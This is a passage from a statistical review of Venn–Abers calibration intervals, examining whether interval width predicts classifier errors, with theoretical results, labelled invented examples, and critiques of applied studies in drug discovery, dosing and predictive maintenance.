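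The theorem also doesn't imply that wide intervals go with more errors. For example, a classifier might give only two scores, 0.1 and 0.5. The calibration set has nine patients at 0.1, none of them sick, and 1,000 patients at 0.5, half of them sick. A new patient at 0.1 gets the interval from 0 to 0.1, and one at 0.5 gets an interval only 0.001 wide. If the observed rates are about right, the classifier almost always labels patients at 0.1 correctly, despite their wider interval, and mislabels half of those at 0.5. If the calibration set instead had 1,000 patients at 0.1 and only nine at 0.5, Theorem 1 would still hold, but the patients with many errors would get the wide intervals.

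Wide intervals are commonly interpreted as a sign of high uncertainty, including by Angelopoulos and colleagues and by Vovk and Petej, but this interpretation is not part of the theorem.

van der Laan and Alaa also propose Venn multicalibration, which extends the finite-sample guarantee to subpopulations. That could help with groups such as women over 60. It is less clear that it helps with wide-interval patients, because whether a patient belongs to that group depends on the calibration set as well as on her measurements.

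Theorem 1 implies that, on average, the lower end of the interval is at most the overall share of positives and the upper end is at least that share. This result doesn't involve the unknown label. Gupta and colleagues regard it as a minimum requirement, which seems right, since a predictor that ignores its inputs can meet it.

### Why intervals for individual risk have to be wide

No method can produce narrow intervals for individual risk without some assumption about the data. Barber (2020) proves this in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* and works out how wide the intervals must be without such an assumption.

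Barber assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. The interval must contain a new patient's true risk with a set probability, such as 90%, averaged over patients, and it must do so for every possible distribution. Her Theorem 1 states that any such 90% interval must also contain the patient's label, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time whenever no exact combination of measurements has positive probability. Barber notes that Vovk and co-authors had proved a closely related result in 2005.

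A valid 90% interval for a patient's risk has to contain her label 90% of the time, because two different worlds can produce the same data. In the first, every patient has a risk of 50%. In the second, the measurements determine who is sick, so every risk is 0 or 1, but sick and healthy patients are so finely mixed that half the patients in any region are sick. If no two patients have identical measurements, a finite data set looks the same in both worlds. In the second world, a patient's risk equals her label, so a valid interval has to contain the label 90% of the time. Since we can't tell from the data which world we are in, the interval has to contain the label equally often in the first.

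Barber turns this into a lower bound on the average length. Write α for the allowed rate of misses. If every patient has the same risk t, and t is between α and 1/2, the average length is at least

1 − α / (2t).

For 90% intervals, this is 0.9 at a risk of 50% and 0.83 at a risk of 30%. A different formula applies to risks below α (10% here) and gives 0.25 at a risk of 5%. None of these numbers depends on the size of the data set.

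The bound is also close to the best possible. Barber constructs a valid method whose average interval length approaches the bound if the risk can be estimated accurately from enough data. The method is useless to a doctor, though, because when the risk is known to be 50%, it returns the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

With α = 0, the bound is 1. An interval that always contained the true probability, whatever the distribution, would therefore have to run from 0 to 1 for practically everyone whose risk is neither 0 nor 1. Venn–Abers intervals are usually much narrower, so they can't be guaranteed to contain an individual patient's true probability.

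Assuming that the risk changes only gradually with the measurements can help, but an accurate estimate may still need a lot of data. Barber cites a rate of n^(−1/(2+d)) for the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate in this setting, where n is the number of cases and d the number of measurements. With ten measurements, a hundred times as much data reduces the error by only about a third.

### What binning buys back

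Gupta and colleagues consider an easier target, the probability given the classifier's score instead of the probability given all the measurements. Even then, if scores can take any value in some range, any method whose intervals are valid for every distribution will produce intervals with an average width of at least 0.5 − α for some distribution. For 90% intervals, that width is 0.4.

The problem disappears if the scores fall into a fixed, finite number of bins, because the hospital then sees many patients in the same bin. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the observed share of positives in every one of B bins differs from the true rate by at most

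√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N,

where N is the number of calibration patients in the bin and V is the variance of their labels. Take ten bins with 1,000 patients each and α = 0.1. In a bin where 30% are sick, the margin is about 0.066, so the interval runs from 0.23 to 0.37. A Venn predictor that uses the same bin as a category gives an interval about 0.001 wide.

The wider interval contains the bin's true average rate with a stated probability. But if the bin mixes patients with a 5% risk and patients with a 55% risk, the interval still misses both risks. Finer bins would separate these patients better, but each bin would have fewer patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected calibration error of the binned probabilities, meaning the average gap between stated and true rates, is at most √(K / 2n) on average for K fixed bins and n calibration patients. With 10,000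 patients, this bound is 0.022 for ten bins and 0.22 for 1,000 bins.

The distance to calibration, which Błasiok and others introduced in 2023, makes it possible to check the calibration of continuous scores too. It is the average difference between a classifier's probabilities and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated classifier. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate how it differs from the expected calibration error. Suppose half the patients are sick, their measurements fully determine who is, and everyone gets the probability 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. If we then shift each patient's probability by a tiny amount that depends on her measurements, so that no two patients share the same number, each number belongs to a single patient whose label is certain. The expected calibration error rises to 0.5, while the distance to calibration stays tiny.

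Angelopoulos and colleagues give an informative upper bound on the distance to calibration that is valid for every distribution. No such bound exists for the expected calibration error when scores are continuous. Theorem 1 doesn't cover a hospital's merged probabilities, but the hospital could check them by setting aside some labelled patients and using the bound on the distance to calibration.

Such a check still averages over all patients. If 2% of them have wide intervals and their merged probabilities are wrong by 0.5, those errors add at most 0.01 to the distance. The hospital has to compare stated and observed rates separately among wide-interval patients to find out whether their probabilities are right.

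## What makes an interval wide

The width of a Venn–Abers interval measures how far one extra label can move the isotonic regression estimate (van der Laan and Alaa, 2024, *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*). One extra label can move an average of four labels much further than an average of 1,000. A wide interval therefore mainly indicates that few calibration cases share the new case's block.

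### One more label in a fixed category

In a category whose membership doesn't depend on the labels, the width is 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. The share q of positives among them makes no difference.

The standard error of the share, √(q(1 − q) / n), depends on q. With 1,000 cases, it is about 0.016 if half are positive and 0.003 if 1% are, while the Venn interval is 0.001 wide either way.

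A category with 1,000 calibration cases, 500 of them positive, gives a new case an interval from 500/1001 to 501/1001, or 0.4995 to 0.5005. The interval is only 0.001 wide, but either label would be wrong about half the time. A category with four calibration cases, all negative, gives an interval from 0 to 0.2. That is 200 times as wide, yet the label 0 may well be right. If every rate of positives was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next case is positive is 1/6.

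The merged probability is also 1/6. In a fixed category with k positives, the log-loss formula simplifies to (k + 1) / (n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, the standard estimate when all rates are equally plausible in advance. The expected error rate is therefore 50% for the narrow interval and about 17% for the wide one.

Löfström and colleagues write that a smaller interval indicates higher certainty about the prediction. This is reasonable if "prediction" means the probability, since 1,000 cases support an estimate of 0.5 better than four cases support an estimate of 0.17, but it is wrong for these two categories if it means the label.

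### Width and distance from 0.5

An interval can be narrow or wide, and near 0.5 or far from it:

| Interval | Calibration cases | p0 to p1 | Merged | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, near 0.5 | 1,000, of which 500 positive | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | 0.50 | The label is a coin toss, and plenty of data support that probability |
| Narrow, far from 0.5 | 1,000, of which 20 positive | 0.020 to 0.021 | 0.02 | The label 0 is right about 98% of the time |
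| Wide, near 0.5 | 4, of which 2 positive | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.50 | The label is a coin toss for now, but more data could change that |
| Wide, far from 0.5 | 4, of which none positive | 0 to 0.20 | 0.17 | The label 0 is probably right, but the probability rests on four cases |

A hospital that looks only at width would flag the cases with four neighbours and miss the case whose probability is near 0.5 but backed by 1,000 cases. More calibration data would not help with that case, because its uncertainty comes from class overlap at that score, but another measurement or a better classifier might. More calibration data would by definition narrow the wide intervals, though it might only confirm that the probability is near 0.5.

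Petej and Vovk interpret their validity theorem, which covers binary labels as a special case, to mean that an interval is "approximately calibrated provided it is narrow enough". A narrow interval around 0.5 fits this interpretation because it gives the right probability for a case that nobody can label reliably from the score.

The two properties are partly dependent after merging. Under log loss, an interval of width w has a merged probability between w / (1 + w) and 1 / (1 + w), because the interval has to fit between 0 and 1 and merging pulls its midpoint towards 0.5. This range is 0.17 to 0.83 at a width of 0.2, and 0.33 to 0.67 at a width of 0.5. If merged probabilities are calibrated, cases with width w must therefore have an error rate of at least w / (1 + w) at a threshold of 0.5.

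This link between width and stated risk of error comes from the merging formula, before anyone has counted an actual error. Other formulas weaken it. Van der Laan and Alaa pull the midpoint m towards the average label ȳ in the calibration set instead of towards 0.5:

p = m + w(ȳ − m).

In a hospital where 10% of calibration patients are sick, the interval from 0 to 0.2 then merges into a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.17. Which value is more accurate depends on whether patients with such intervals resemble the average patient, which can't be determined from the width.

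### When the label changes the block

Under isotonic regression, the new case may belong to one block with the label 0 and to another with the label 1. The block for label 0 tends to reach further down the scores, and the one for label 1 further up. Let c be the number of cases in both blocks and t the number in at least one, counting the new case each time. Then

1/t ≤ p1 − p0 ≤ 1/c.

The upper limit follows from how pooling works. If we cut a pooled block in two, the right part never has a higher average than the left part, because otherwise the two parts would have stayed separate. The c shared cases are the right end of the label-0 block, so their average with the new case labelled 0 is at most p0. They are also the left end of the label-1 block, so their average with the new case labelled 1 is at least p1. The two averages differ in only one of the c labels, so they are 1/c apart, and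 p1 − p0 is at most 1/c. A similar argument for all t cases gives the lower limit.

For the new case at 0.15 in the ten-case example, c is 2 and t is 6, so the width had to be between 0.17 and 0.50, and it was 0.40. If the blocks are the same under both labels, c = t and the formula for a fixed category applies again.

The average width is roughly the number of blocks divided by n, the number of calibration cases. In a block of N cases, the width is about 1/N at each of the N scores, so the widths in each block add up to about 1, and the widths over the whole calibration set add up to roughly the number of blocks. A staircase with 40 steps and 10,000 calibration cases would give an average width of about 0.004.

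### How large the blocks are

Isotonic regression pools neighbouring examples into a block when chance puts their labels in the wrong order. This gives a heuristic for block size when the true probability rises smoothly with the score, but it ignores constant factors, and individual blocks can be much larger or smaller.

1. Line up the n calibration cases by score. Let r be the rate at which the probability p rises near the new case, scaled so that r = 1 means it would rise by 1 over the whole line.
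2. Across N neighbouring cases, the probability rises by about rN/n.
3. The share of positives among N cases has a random error of about √(p(1 − p) / N).
4. While the random error is larger than the rise, chance often reverses the order and pooling continues. It mostly stops when the two are about equal.
5. Setting them equal gives N ≈ (n√(p(1 − p)) / r)^(2/3).

Blocks grow in proportion to n^(2/3), and the width shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3). With p = 0.5 and r = 1, a calibration set of 1,000 cases gives blocks of about 63 cases and widths of about 0.016. A set of 10,000 gives blocks of about 290 and widths of about 0.003.

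Van der Laan and Alaa also report that each flat segment typically contains on the order of n^(2/3) observations. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use isotonic regression to check forecasts and cite theory in which the error of the fitted curve shrinks as n^(−1/3) if scores vary continuously. This rate is consistent with the segment size, because a share based on n^(2/3) cases has a random error of the same order.

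If the classifier gives only a few distinct scores, the error shrinks faster, as n^(−1/2). Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that the blocks eventually match those scores, after which the number of cases per block grows in proportion to n. The width then shrinks as 1/n, as it does in a fixed category. In both settings, the width shrinks as the square of the estimation error. For a block of 63 cases at p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.063, already four times the width.

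Block size is still useful for judging that error. *Confidence intervals for multiple isotonic regression and other monotone models* (2020) builds confidence intervals from the block around a point, which avoids estimating how steep the unknown curve is there. A hospital that wants to express uncertainty about the probability could similarly report the block size N, or an interval whose width shrinks as 1/√N.

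### Why width and error can rise together

According to the heuristic, intervals are wide where the probability rises quickly from one case to the next. This happens where the calibration curve is steep or where scores are sparse. A classifier that separates the classes well gives most cases scores near the ends of the range and few in between, so the probability rises sharply over a small number of cases. Errors are also concentrated in that middle range, where the probabilities are close to 0.5.

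Suppose the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over only 10% of the cases and changes slowly over the rest. A second classifier spreads the cases evenly, so that the probability rises at the same rate everywhere. With 1,000 calibration cases, the heuristic gives:

| Classifier | Probability | Rate r | Block size | Width | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few cases in the middle | 0.1 | 0.44 | 77 | 0.013 | 10% |
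| Few cases in the middle | 0.5 | 6 | 19 | 0.052 | 50% |
| Cases spread evenly | 0.1 | 1 | 45 | 0.022 | 10% |
| Cases spread evenly | 0.5 | 1 | 63 | 0.016 | 50% |

For the first classifier, the intervals are four times as wide at 0.5 as at 0.1, so width would work as a warning of errors. For the second, they are wider at 0.1, where the classifier makes fewer errors. Labels near 0.5 are noisier, so isotonic regression has to pool more of them before the order becomes clear. The resulting larger blocks give narrower intervals. A correlation between width and error on one data set may therefore reflect how the classifier distributes its scores more than a general property of Venn–Abers intervals.

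Real data can have large blocks in the middle too. Dimitriadis and colleagues apply isotonic regression to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, from a 52-member ensemble of weather simulations. All forecasts between 21/52 and 42/52 (40% to 81%) fall into a single block, in which it rained 48.1% of the time. The block must contain at least 27 cases to produce that percentage, so a new forecast that joined it under both labels would get an interval at most 0.036 wide, even though rain is nearly as likely as not.

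Petej and Vovk's regression simulations show how noise can narrow the intervals. The simulations use gradient boosting (an ensemble of decision trees) as the underlying model and 10,000 examples per data set, and average widths are given as a fraction of the standard deviation of the labels. In the Friedman 3 data set, the label is an arctangent, which never exceeds 1.57 in size, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The label is thus almost pure noise, and the average width is 0.076. In Friedman 2, gradient boosting is very accurate, with a typical error of 15 compared with 138 for linear regression, but the average width is 0.255, more than three times as large.

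These are averages for numerical labels, so they don't show how width and error relate among the cases of one classifier. But they fit the heuristic. When a model predicts well, the outcome rises clearly with the prediction, so isotonic regression pools the cases into smaller blocks.

Regression widths also depend on how extreme the two trial labels are. On Petej and Vovk's data set with outliers, trimming more of the extreme labels reduced the average width from 0.392 to 0.126 without any additional data. Binary trial labels are always 0 and 1, so this effect doesn't arise in classification.

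### Same score, same width

In the inductive version, once the hospital has trained its model and chosen its calibration set, a patient's score alone determines both probabilities. The algorithm of Vovk and colleagues can therefore prepare its table of results in advance. In their 2025 paper, van der Laan and Alaa use the same property to save computing time by running their version on a grid of scores instead of on individual inputs.

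Two patients with the same score therefore always get the same interval, even if one of them is unusual. Suppose the calibration set consists of adults, and the top block has 500 patients, all of them sick. A child whose blood values produce a score in that block gets an interval from 500/501 to 1, if the block doesn't change with her label. The width is 0.002, the same as for an adult in that block with typical values. An extreme score makes little difference, since a score far above every calibration score gets the same interval as one just above the highest.

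An unusual input can widen the interval only if it moves the classifier's score into a region with small blocks. Whether it does depends on the classifier, because the calibration step receives the score, not the input.

The merged probability also determines the width. As the score rises, p0 and p1 each rise or stay level, and the merged probability rises whenever either of them does. Two patients with the same merged probability must therefore have the same p0 and p1, and so the same width. A rule that refers everyone with a width above 0.1 to a doctor is equivalent to a list of score ranges, which the hospital could write down in advance.

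This complicates comparing patients who have the same merged probability but different interval widths, because there are no such patients within a single inductive predictor. The test has to use a band of similar probabilities, such as 0.78 to 0.82, or combine results from several calibration sets. Within a band, patients with wide and narrow intervals will also differ slightly in their scores, and the analysis has to allow for that.

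### Letting the input affect the width

In several modifications, the interval depends on more than one score. The original Venn–Abers predictor does this by retraining the model with the new case under each label. Vovk and Petej argue that people rarely know in advance how flexible their scoring function is relative to the size of the data set, and that the gap between p0 and p1 gives "some indication" of this.

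A nearest-neighbour classifier can produce wide intervals however large the data set is. Suppose a patient's score is the label of the most similar patient in the training data, which includes the patient herself with an assumed label. Her score is 0 if her assumed label is 0 and 1 if it is 1, and every other patient's score equals that patient's own label. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 1 for everyone, even with a million patients. If the score is instead the share of positives among the five most similar patients, again including her, changing her assumed label moves the score by 0.2, and the width stays near 0.2 however many patients are added.

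In the inductive version, the interval's width does not reflect this flexibility. A one-neighbour model trained separately gives each new patient a score of 0 or 1. If 5,000 calibration patients have each score and sickness is more common among those scored 1, every new patient gets an interval about 0.0002 wide, even though the model bases each score on a single training patient.

Retraining can also widen the interval for an unusual input. In a logistic regression, a patient whose measurements are far from everyone else's usually influences the fitted model more than a typical patient does, so her own score tends to change more between the two runs. In the nearest-neighbour examples, however, an unusual patient gets about the same width as a typical one, because every patient counts equally in her own score. So the original version isn't guaranteed to give unusual inputs wider intervals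 either.

In the cross version, two patients with the same score under one model may have different scores under another, so their combined intervals can differ. The combined width can miss disagreement between models, so a hospital that cares about this disagreement would do better to report the spread of the merged probabilities across folds.

Vovk and colleagues mention another way to use two models but don't pursue it. Each patient gets a score from each model, and one patient ranks above another only if neither of her scores is lower. Isotonic regression also works with this partial order, and the validity guarantee still holds. Some unusual inputs would then get wide intervals. If one model scores a patient very high and the other very low, few calibration patients may rank above or below her. If none do, nothing constrains her estimate, and her interval runs from 0 to 1.

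Calibrating each group separately makes the width of a group's intervals depend on how many calibration cases that group has. Suppose the hospital has 980 adults and 20 children in its calibration set and runs Venn–Abers on each group separately. If the probability rises equally steeply in both groups, the n^(−2/3) heuristic predicts that the children's intervals will be about 13 times as wide as the adults'. A child and an adult with the same score no longer get the same interval. But the hospital has to choose the groups in advance, so a patient who is unusual in some other way still gets an ordinary interval for her group.

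Venn multicalibration, from van der Laan and Alaa's 2025 paper, adjusts predictions using functions of the inputs. With squared-error loss and labels between 0 and 1, the interval's width equals the input's leverage, a regression term for how much the fitted value at an input changes per unit change in that input's label. Leverage is high for inputs unlike those in the calibration set, so an unusual patient gets a wider interval if the chosen functions capture what is unusual about her.

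Intervals can become very wide for everyone. In van der Laan and Alaa's experiments, the average width ranged from 0.0086, with 4,354 calibration cases and 18 features, to 0.665, with 797 cases and 101 features. They link wide intervals to having few cases per feature. That ratio is only a rough guide, because two data sets with about 50 cases per feature had average widths of 0.0088 and 0.143. The difference may arise because average leverage depends on the number of fitted functions, and their method uses several for each continuous feature.

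A difficulty estimate can also affect the interval. Calibrated Explanations, a software package that explains individual predictions, can rescale a classifier's probabilities by each case's estimated difficulty before it runs Venn–Abers, according to its documentation page *Difficulty-Normalized Reject for Conformal Classification*. The estimate might reflect how far a patient is from the nearest training cases. Two patients with the same classifier probability of 0.9 can then end up in different blocks.

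The width still depends on a single score, but the score now includes difficulty. A harder case doesn't necessarily get a wider interval. If rescaling moves a patient from 0.9 to 0.6 and the block at 0.6 has more calibration cases, her interval becomes narrower. The documentation advises users to fit the difficulty estimator before calibration and without the calibration labels, since the guarantee requires the same scoring rule for calibration and new cases.

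The developers tested the rescaling with a rule that accepts a case only if its conformal prediction set has exactly one label. Adding difficulty estimates reduced the share of cases accepted by 22.2 percentage points and increased the share of errors caught by 11.5 points, but accuracy among accepted cases fell by 10.9 points. With a variant of the rule that also considers interval width, the share of cases accepted fell by 9.7 points, the share of errors caught rose by 4.9 points, and accuracy among accepted cases fell by 12.2 points. These results are poor, because rejecting additional cases at random would, on average, leave accuracy among accepted cases unchanged.

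The developers also applied difficulty directly to the scores behind the prediction sets, without rescaling the probabilities. At similar rejection rates, between 10% and 40%, the change in accuracy among accepted cases ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 0.9 points. The developers keep this option experimental in Calibrated Explanations and warn that a difficulty estimator correlated with age, gender or race could cause some groups to be rejected too often. They had not broken down the results by subgroup for any of the 46 data sets in these tests.

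## Tests of width against error in classifiers

To test whether wide intervals predict wrong labels, a hospital needs labelled patients whom it used for neither training nor calibration. It runs the classifier on them, records each patient's interval width and merged probability, and checks whether the predicted label is correct. It can then measure how strongly width is associated with error. Even a strong association isn't enough to make width useful, because the hospital already has the merged probability, and width must improve on the error predictions it can make from that alone.

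### How to measure a warning

The most direct measure is the error rate by width band. The hospital sorts the test patients by interval width, divides them into, say, five bands with equal numbers of patients, and calculates the share of wrong labels in each. The bands have to be large because errors are rare. If two bands of 500 patients have error rates of 5% and 7%, the standard error of the 2-point difference is 1.5 points, so chance could easily produce it.

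The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not require a choice of bands. When width is used to detect errors, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a wider interval than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that width detects errors no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong label has a wider interval than every right one. The AUC depends only on the order of the widths, which is useful because larger calibration sets generally make intervals narrower, so a fixed cut-off such as 0.1 means different things at hospitals with calibration sets of different sizes.

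A risk–coverage curve most closely matches the decision the hospital faces. The hospital could send the patients with the widest intervals to a doctor and let the classifier label the rest. The curve shows the classifier's error rate on the patients it labels, for each share of patients it could be given. If width is informative, this error rate falls as the hospital sends more patients to the doctor; otherwise the curve is flat on average, because the remaining patients have the same error rate as everyone else.

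For all three measures, the hospital should repeat the calculation with the merged probability in place of the width. With a threshold of 0.5, it ranks patients by how close their merged probability is to 0.5. At other thresholds, the expected error rate is a fairer comparison for width, because two patients equally close to the threshold can have very different chances of being mislabeled. With a threshold of 0.2, a patient at 0.21 gets the label 1, which is wrong 79% of the time if the probabilities are calibrated, while a patient at 0.19 gets the label 0, which is wrong 19% of the time.

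The hospital can also compare the number of errors in a width band with the number it should have expected. At a threshold of 0.5, the expected number is the sum of the smaller of p and 1 − p over the patients in the band, where p is the merged probability. Suppose this sum is 40 for 200 patients with wide intervals. If about 40 of their labels are wrong, the merged probabilities already reflected the risk. If 60 are wrong, the merged probabilities understate the risk of error for patients with wide intervals, since chance would rarely add more than about 11 errors. This check works even with a single inductive predictor, which never gives patients identical probabilities but different widths. The result may be specific to one calibration set, so the hospital should repeat the check with several random splits of its data.

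### How width can look informative without adding anything

In an invented example, a classifier labels 10,000 cases. Of these, 8,000 are clear, with probabilities near 0 or 1, and 2,000 are borderline, with probabilities near 0.5.

| Invented cases | Wide intervals | Errors | Narrow intervals | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 16 (2%) | 7,200 | 144 (2%) |
| Borderline | 1,200 | 480 (40%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
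| All | 2,000 | 496 (24.8%) | 8,000 | 464 (5.8%) |

Across all cases, the label is wrong more than four times as often when the interval is wide. This is only because 60% of the cases with wide intervals are borderline, compared with 10% of those with narrow ones. The error rate is 40% among borderline cases and 2% among clear ones, regardless of interval width.

The other measures are just as misleading on their own. Width detects errors with an AUC of about 0.68, which many people would accept as a modest success, but the division into clear and borderline cases has an AUC of 0.85. If staff can review 2,000 cases, sending them the ones with wide intervals leaves an error rate of 5.8% among the rest. Sending them the borderline cases leaves 2%, and choosing at random leaves about 9.6%. A deferral rule based on width would therefore beat chance but let through almost three times as many errors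 as a rule based on the merged probability.

Pooling can also hide a real effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the 8,000 clear cases have wide intervals and an error rate of 3%, while the other half have narrow intervals and an error rate of 1%. Of the 2,000 borderline cases, 200 have wide intervals and an error rate of 50%, while the other 1,800 have narrow intervals and an error rate of 39%. In both groups, the label is wrong more often when the interval is wide, but over all the cases the error rate is 5.2% for wide intervals and 12.8% for narrow ones. So a study that finds no pooled association, or even a negative one, does not prove that width is useless.

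### Molecules and protein targets

Drug researchers use classifiers to predict whether a molecule will be active against a particular protein, the target. Mervin, Afzal, Engkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison Of Scaling Methods To Obtain Calibrated Probabilities Of Activity*, compared Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn–Abers on scores from naive Bayes models, support vector machines and random forests, which average many decision trees. They used AstraZeneca's data on about 40 million molecule–target pairs across 2,112 targets.

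They tested the methods on two splits of the data. The first was random but kept the proportions of active and inactive molecules the same. The second held out 20% of the scaffolds, the core structures of molecules, so the test molecules had cores missing from the training data. Venn–Abers gave the best calibration and the lowest Brier score (the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome) with every algorithm in both tests. It worked even with small calibration sets. Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes made the probabilities worse, particularly for random forests.

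Mervin and colleagues found a large gap between the lower and upper probabilities for molecules that were neither very similar nor very dissimilar to the active molecules in the training data. They describe these molecules as difficult to predict and suggest using the gap as an estimate of uncertainty. Their study comes closer than the others in this section to testing width against error, but in the abstract they infer the difficulty from the similarity and give no error rates for molecules with large or small gaps.

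That inference does not solve the problem of the invented table. A molecule will usually get a higher probability of activity the more closely it resembles known active molecules. Molecules with an intermediate resemblance are therefore likely to get middling probabilities, so they would be the borderline cases, and a chemist could find them from the merged probability alone. To show that the gap adds something, one would have to compare molecules with similar merged probabilities, and few data sets suit this as well as one with 40 million pairs.

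Researchers often lack confirmed inactive molecules, so they add molecules that they presume are inactive because they are dissimilar to the active ones, a technique called sphere exclusion. Mervin and colleagues also found that this technique artificially improved the overall Brier score and produced overconfident models. Adding easy cases can similarly make width appear to track error better. If we add 8,000 cases to the first invented table, all with narrow intervals and correct labels, the error rate for narrow intervals falls from 5.8% to 2.9% and the AUC of width rises from 0.68 to 0.71, even though the original 10,000 cases are unchanged.

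AstraZeneca was already using Venn–Abers internally when the paper came out. The more recent *Explicit applicability domain calculations* (2026) examines how reliable these estimates are for compounds unlike the training data.

### Width and errors in predicted doses

*CASCADE Conformal Prediction* compares interval width with error in the predicted size of a dose change, not with error in a label. In its two-stage system for Parkinson's disease, a classifier estimates the probability that a hospital patient needs a change of medication, and a regression model predicts how large the change should be. Both stages use XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The data cover 631 admissions at the University of Florida's hospitals, of which 20%, or about 126, were used for calibration.

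The regression model gives an interval for the dose change, which should contain the actual change for 80% of patients. Standard conformal prediction gives every patient an interval of the same length. The researchers instead multiply the length by

1 + β(u / ū − 1),

where u is the patient's Venn–Abers width, ū is the average width and β sets how strongly width counts. With their preferred value of β = 0.7, a patient whose width is twice the average gets a factor of 1.7, and one whose width is half the average gets 0.65.

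This only makes sense if dose predictions are less accurate for patients with wide Venn–Abers intervals. The results for fixed-length intervals provide a test, because an interval of the same length for everyone should miss more often where the errors are larger. Dividing the patients into three groups by width gives the following results, where coverage is the share of patients whose actual dose change was inside the interval:

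| Venn–Abers width | Coverage at fixed length (0.113) | Scaled length | Coverage at scaled length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 81.1% | 0.069 | 69.7% |
| Middle | 86.5% | 0.100 | 82.0% |
| Widest | 85.4% | 0.292 | 91.7% |

The fixed-length intervals missed 14.6% of the patients with the widest Venn–Abers intervals and 18.9% of those with the narrowest, so there is no sign of larger errors where the intervals are wide. The percentages are consistent with groups of 122, 89 and 96 patients, which makes the standard error of this difference about 5 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect in the expected direction. A second set of results without scaling (β = 0) also showed no clear trend, with coverage of 80.3%, 83.1% and 81.2%.

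Scaling by width made coverage much less even. Coverage in the narrowest group fell well below the 80% target, while the widest group, which had already exceeded the target with fixed-length intervals, received intervals more than twice as long. The scaled method also did worse on the Winkler score, which penalises both long intervals and misses, scoring 0.392 against 0.282 for the fixed method. The researchers accept this in exchange for more caution with patients whose predictions are uncertain. That would be reasonable if those patients had larger dose errors, but the fixed-length results provide no evidence that they do.

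Some of their other results are more favourable to width. In one variant, they calibrated each group separately, so each group's interval length depended on the dose errors of its own calibration patients. The widest group's interval was then about twice as long as the narrowest group's (0.181 against 0.090). When they aimed for 90% or 95% coverage instead of 80%, the ratio was 2.47, which is weak evidence that very large dose errors were more common among patients with wide Venn–Abers intervals. But each group had at most about 42 calibration patients, so at 95% the length depends on one or two extreme errors.

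The ratio also varied a lot with the set-up. It was 1.07 with logistic regression for the first stage and linear regression for the second. For patients the classifier had flagged for a change, it was 0.83, so those with the widest Venn–Abers intervals got shorter dose intervals than those with the narrowest.

The result for flagged patients is the most relevant to classifier errors. The main analysis includes only patients who truly needed a change, to keep the classifier's mistakes out of the comparison. The analysis of flagged patients includes those the classifier flagged wrongly. Its fixed interval length was 0.662, compared with 0.113 in the main analysis, so the dose errors were much larger. If wide Venn–Abers intervals had singled out the wrongly flagged patients, the group with the widest ones should have needed the longest dose intervals. The ratio of 0.83 is only weak evidence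 that they did not, since wrong flags may not be the only reason for the larger errors.

The paper also presents as validation a correlation of 0.999 between Venn–Abers width and the length of the dose interval. This correlation follows from the formula, which makes the interval longer as the width increases, and it would be just as high if the widths were random numbers.

The researchers introduce their idea with two patients, one with a 99% probability of needing a change and one with a 55% probability. These patients differ in how close their probabilities are to 0.5, but not necessarily in the width of their probability intervals. None of the compared methods scales the dose intervals by closeness to 0.5, which would have shown whether width was needed.

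### Width as a measure of explanations

In an earlier study, *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022) compared interval widths for explanations of a classifier. They trained XGBoost classifiers on 12 public data sets and explained the classifiers' outputs with simple if-then rules. Some rules came from Anchors, an established explanation method, and others from association rule mining, which searches for conditions that often occur together with a particular output. For most data sets, they used 20% of the cases for calibration.

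In a Venn predictor, the calibration cases that meet a rule's conditions form a category. The labels in that category are the classifier's outputs, not the true outcomes, so the probabilities express how often the rule agrees with the classifier. A rule that repeats the classifier's mistake counts as correct. Even a strong relationship between interval width and disagreement would therefore not be evidence about the classifier's errors.

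A rule that covers n calibration cases gets an interval 1 / (n + 1) wide, so comparing widths amounts to comparing how many cases the rules cover. Alkhatib and colleagues found that, on a simple average over rules, the mined rules had significantly narrower intervals than those from Anchors. When they gave more weight to rules that cover more cases, the difference was no longer significant. The weighting itself may have removed it, since a rule's width multiplied by n is n / (n + 1), which is close to 1 for any rule that covers more than a handful of cases.

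They measured how decisive a rule is separately from interval width, using the difference between the lower probabilities of the two classes. A rule that covers 100 cases, split evenly between the classes, has an interval only 0.01 wide but scores 0 on this measure. A rule that covers four cases, all of the same class, has an interval 0.2 wide and scores 0.8. The mined rules did significantly better on this measure, with or without the weighting. Later studies that used interval width would have benefited from measuring decisiveness separately too.

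### Machine failures

Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd (2023) applied the method to a standard data set on machine failures in *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers*. The data set has 10,000 cases, including 339 failures, and six features such as torque and tool wear. They calibrated decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models and averaged the results over ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation.

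They measured success by the expected calibration error, and Venn–Abers did well. Among the cases that the random forest predicted to be failures, this error fell from 0.147 to 0.026. For decision trees it fell from 0.086 to 0.016, and for XGBoost only from 0.036 to 0.031. All these numbers describe merged probabilities. For width, Johansson and colleagues give four example predictions from the random forest, shown here with their widths and merged probabilities:

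| True label | Interval | Width | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.41 to 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

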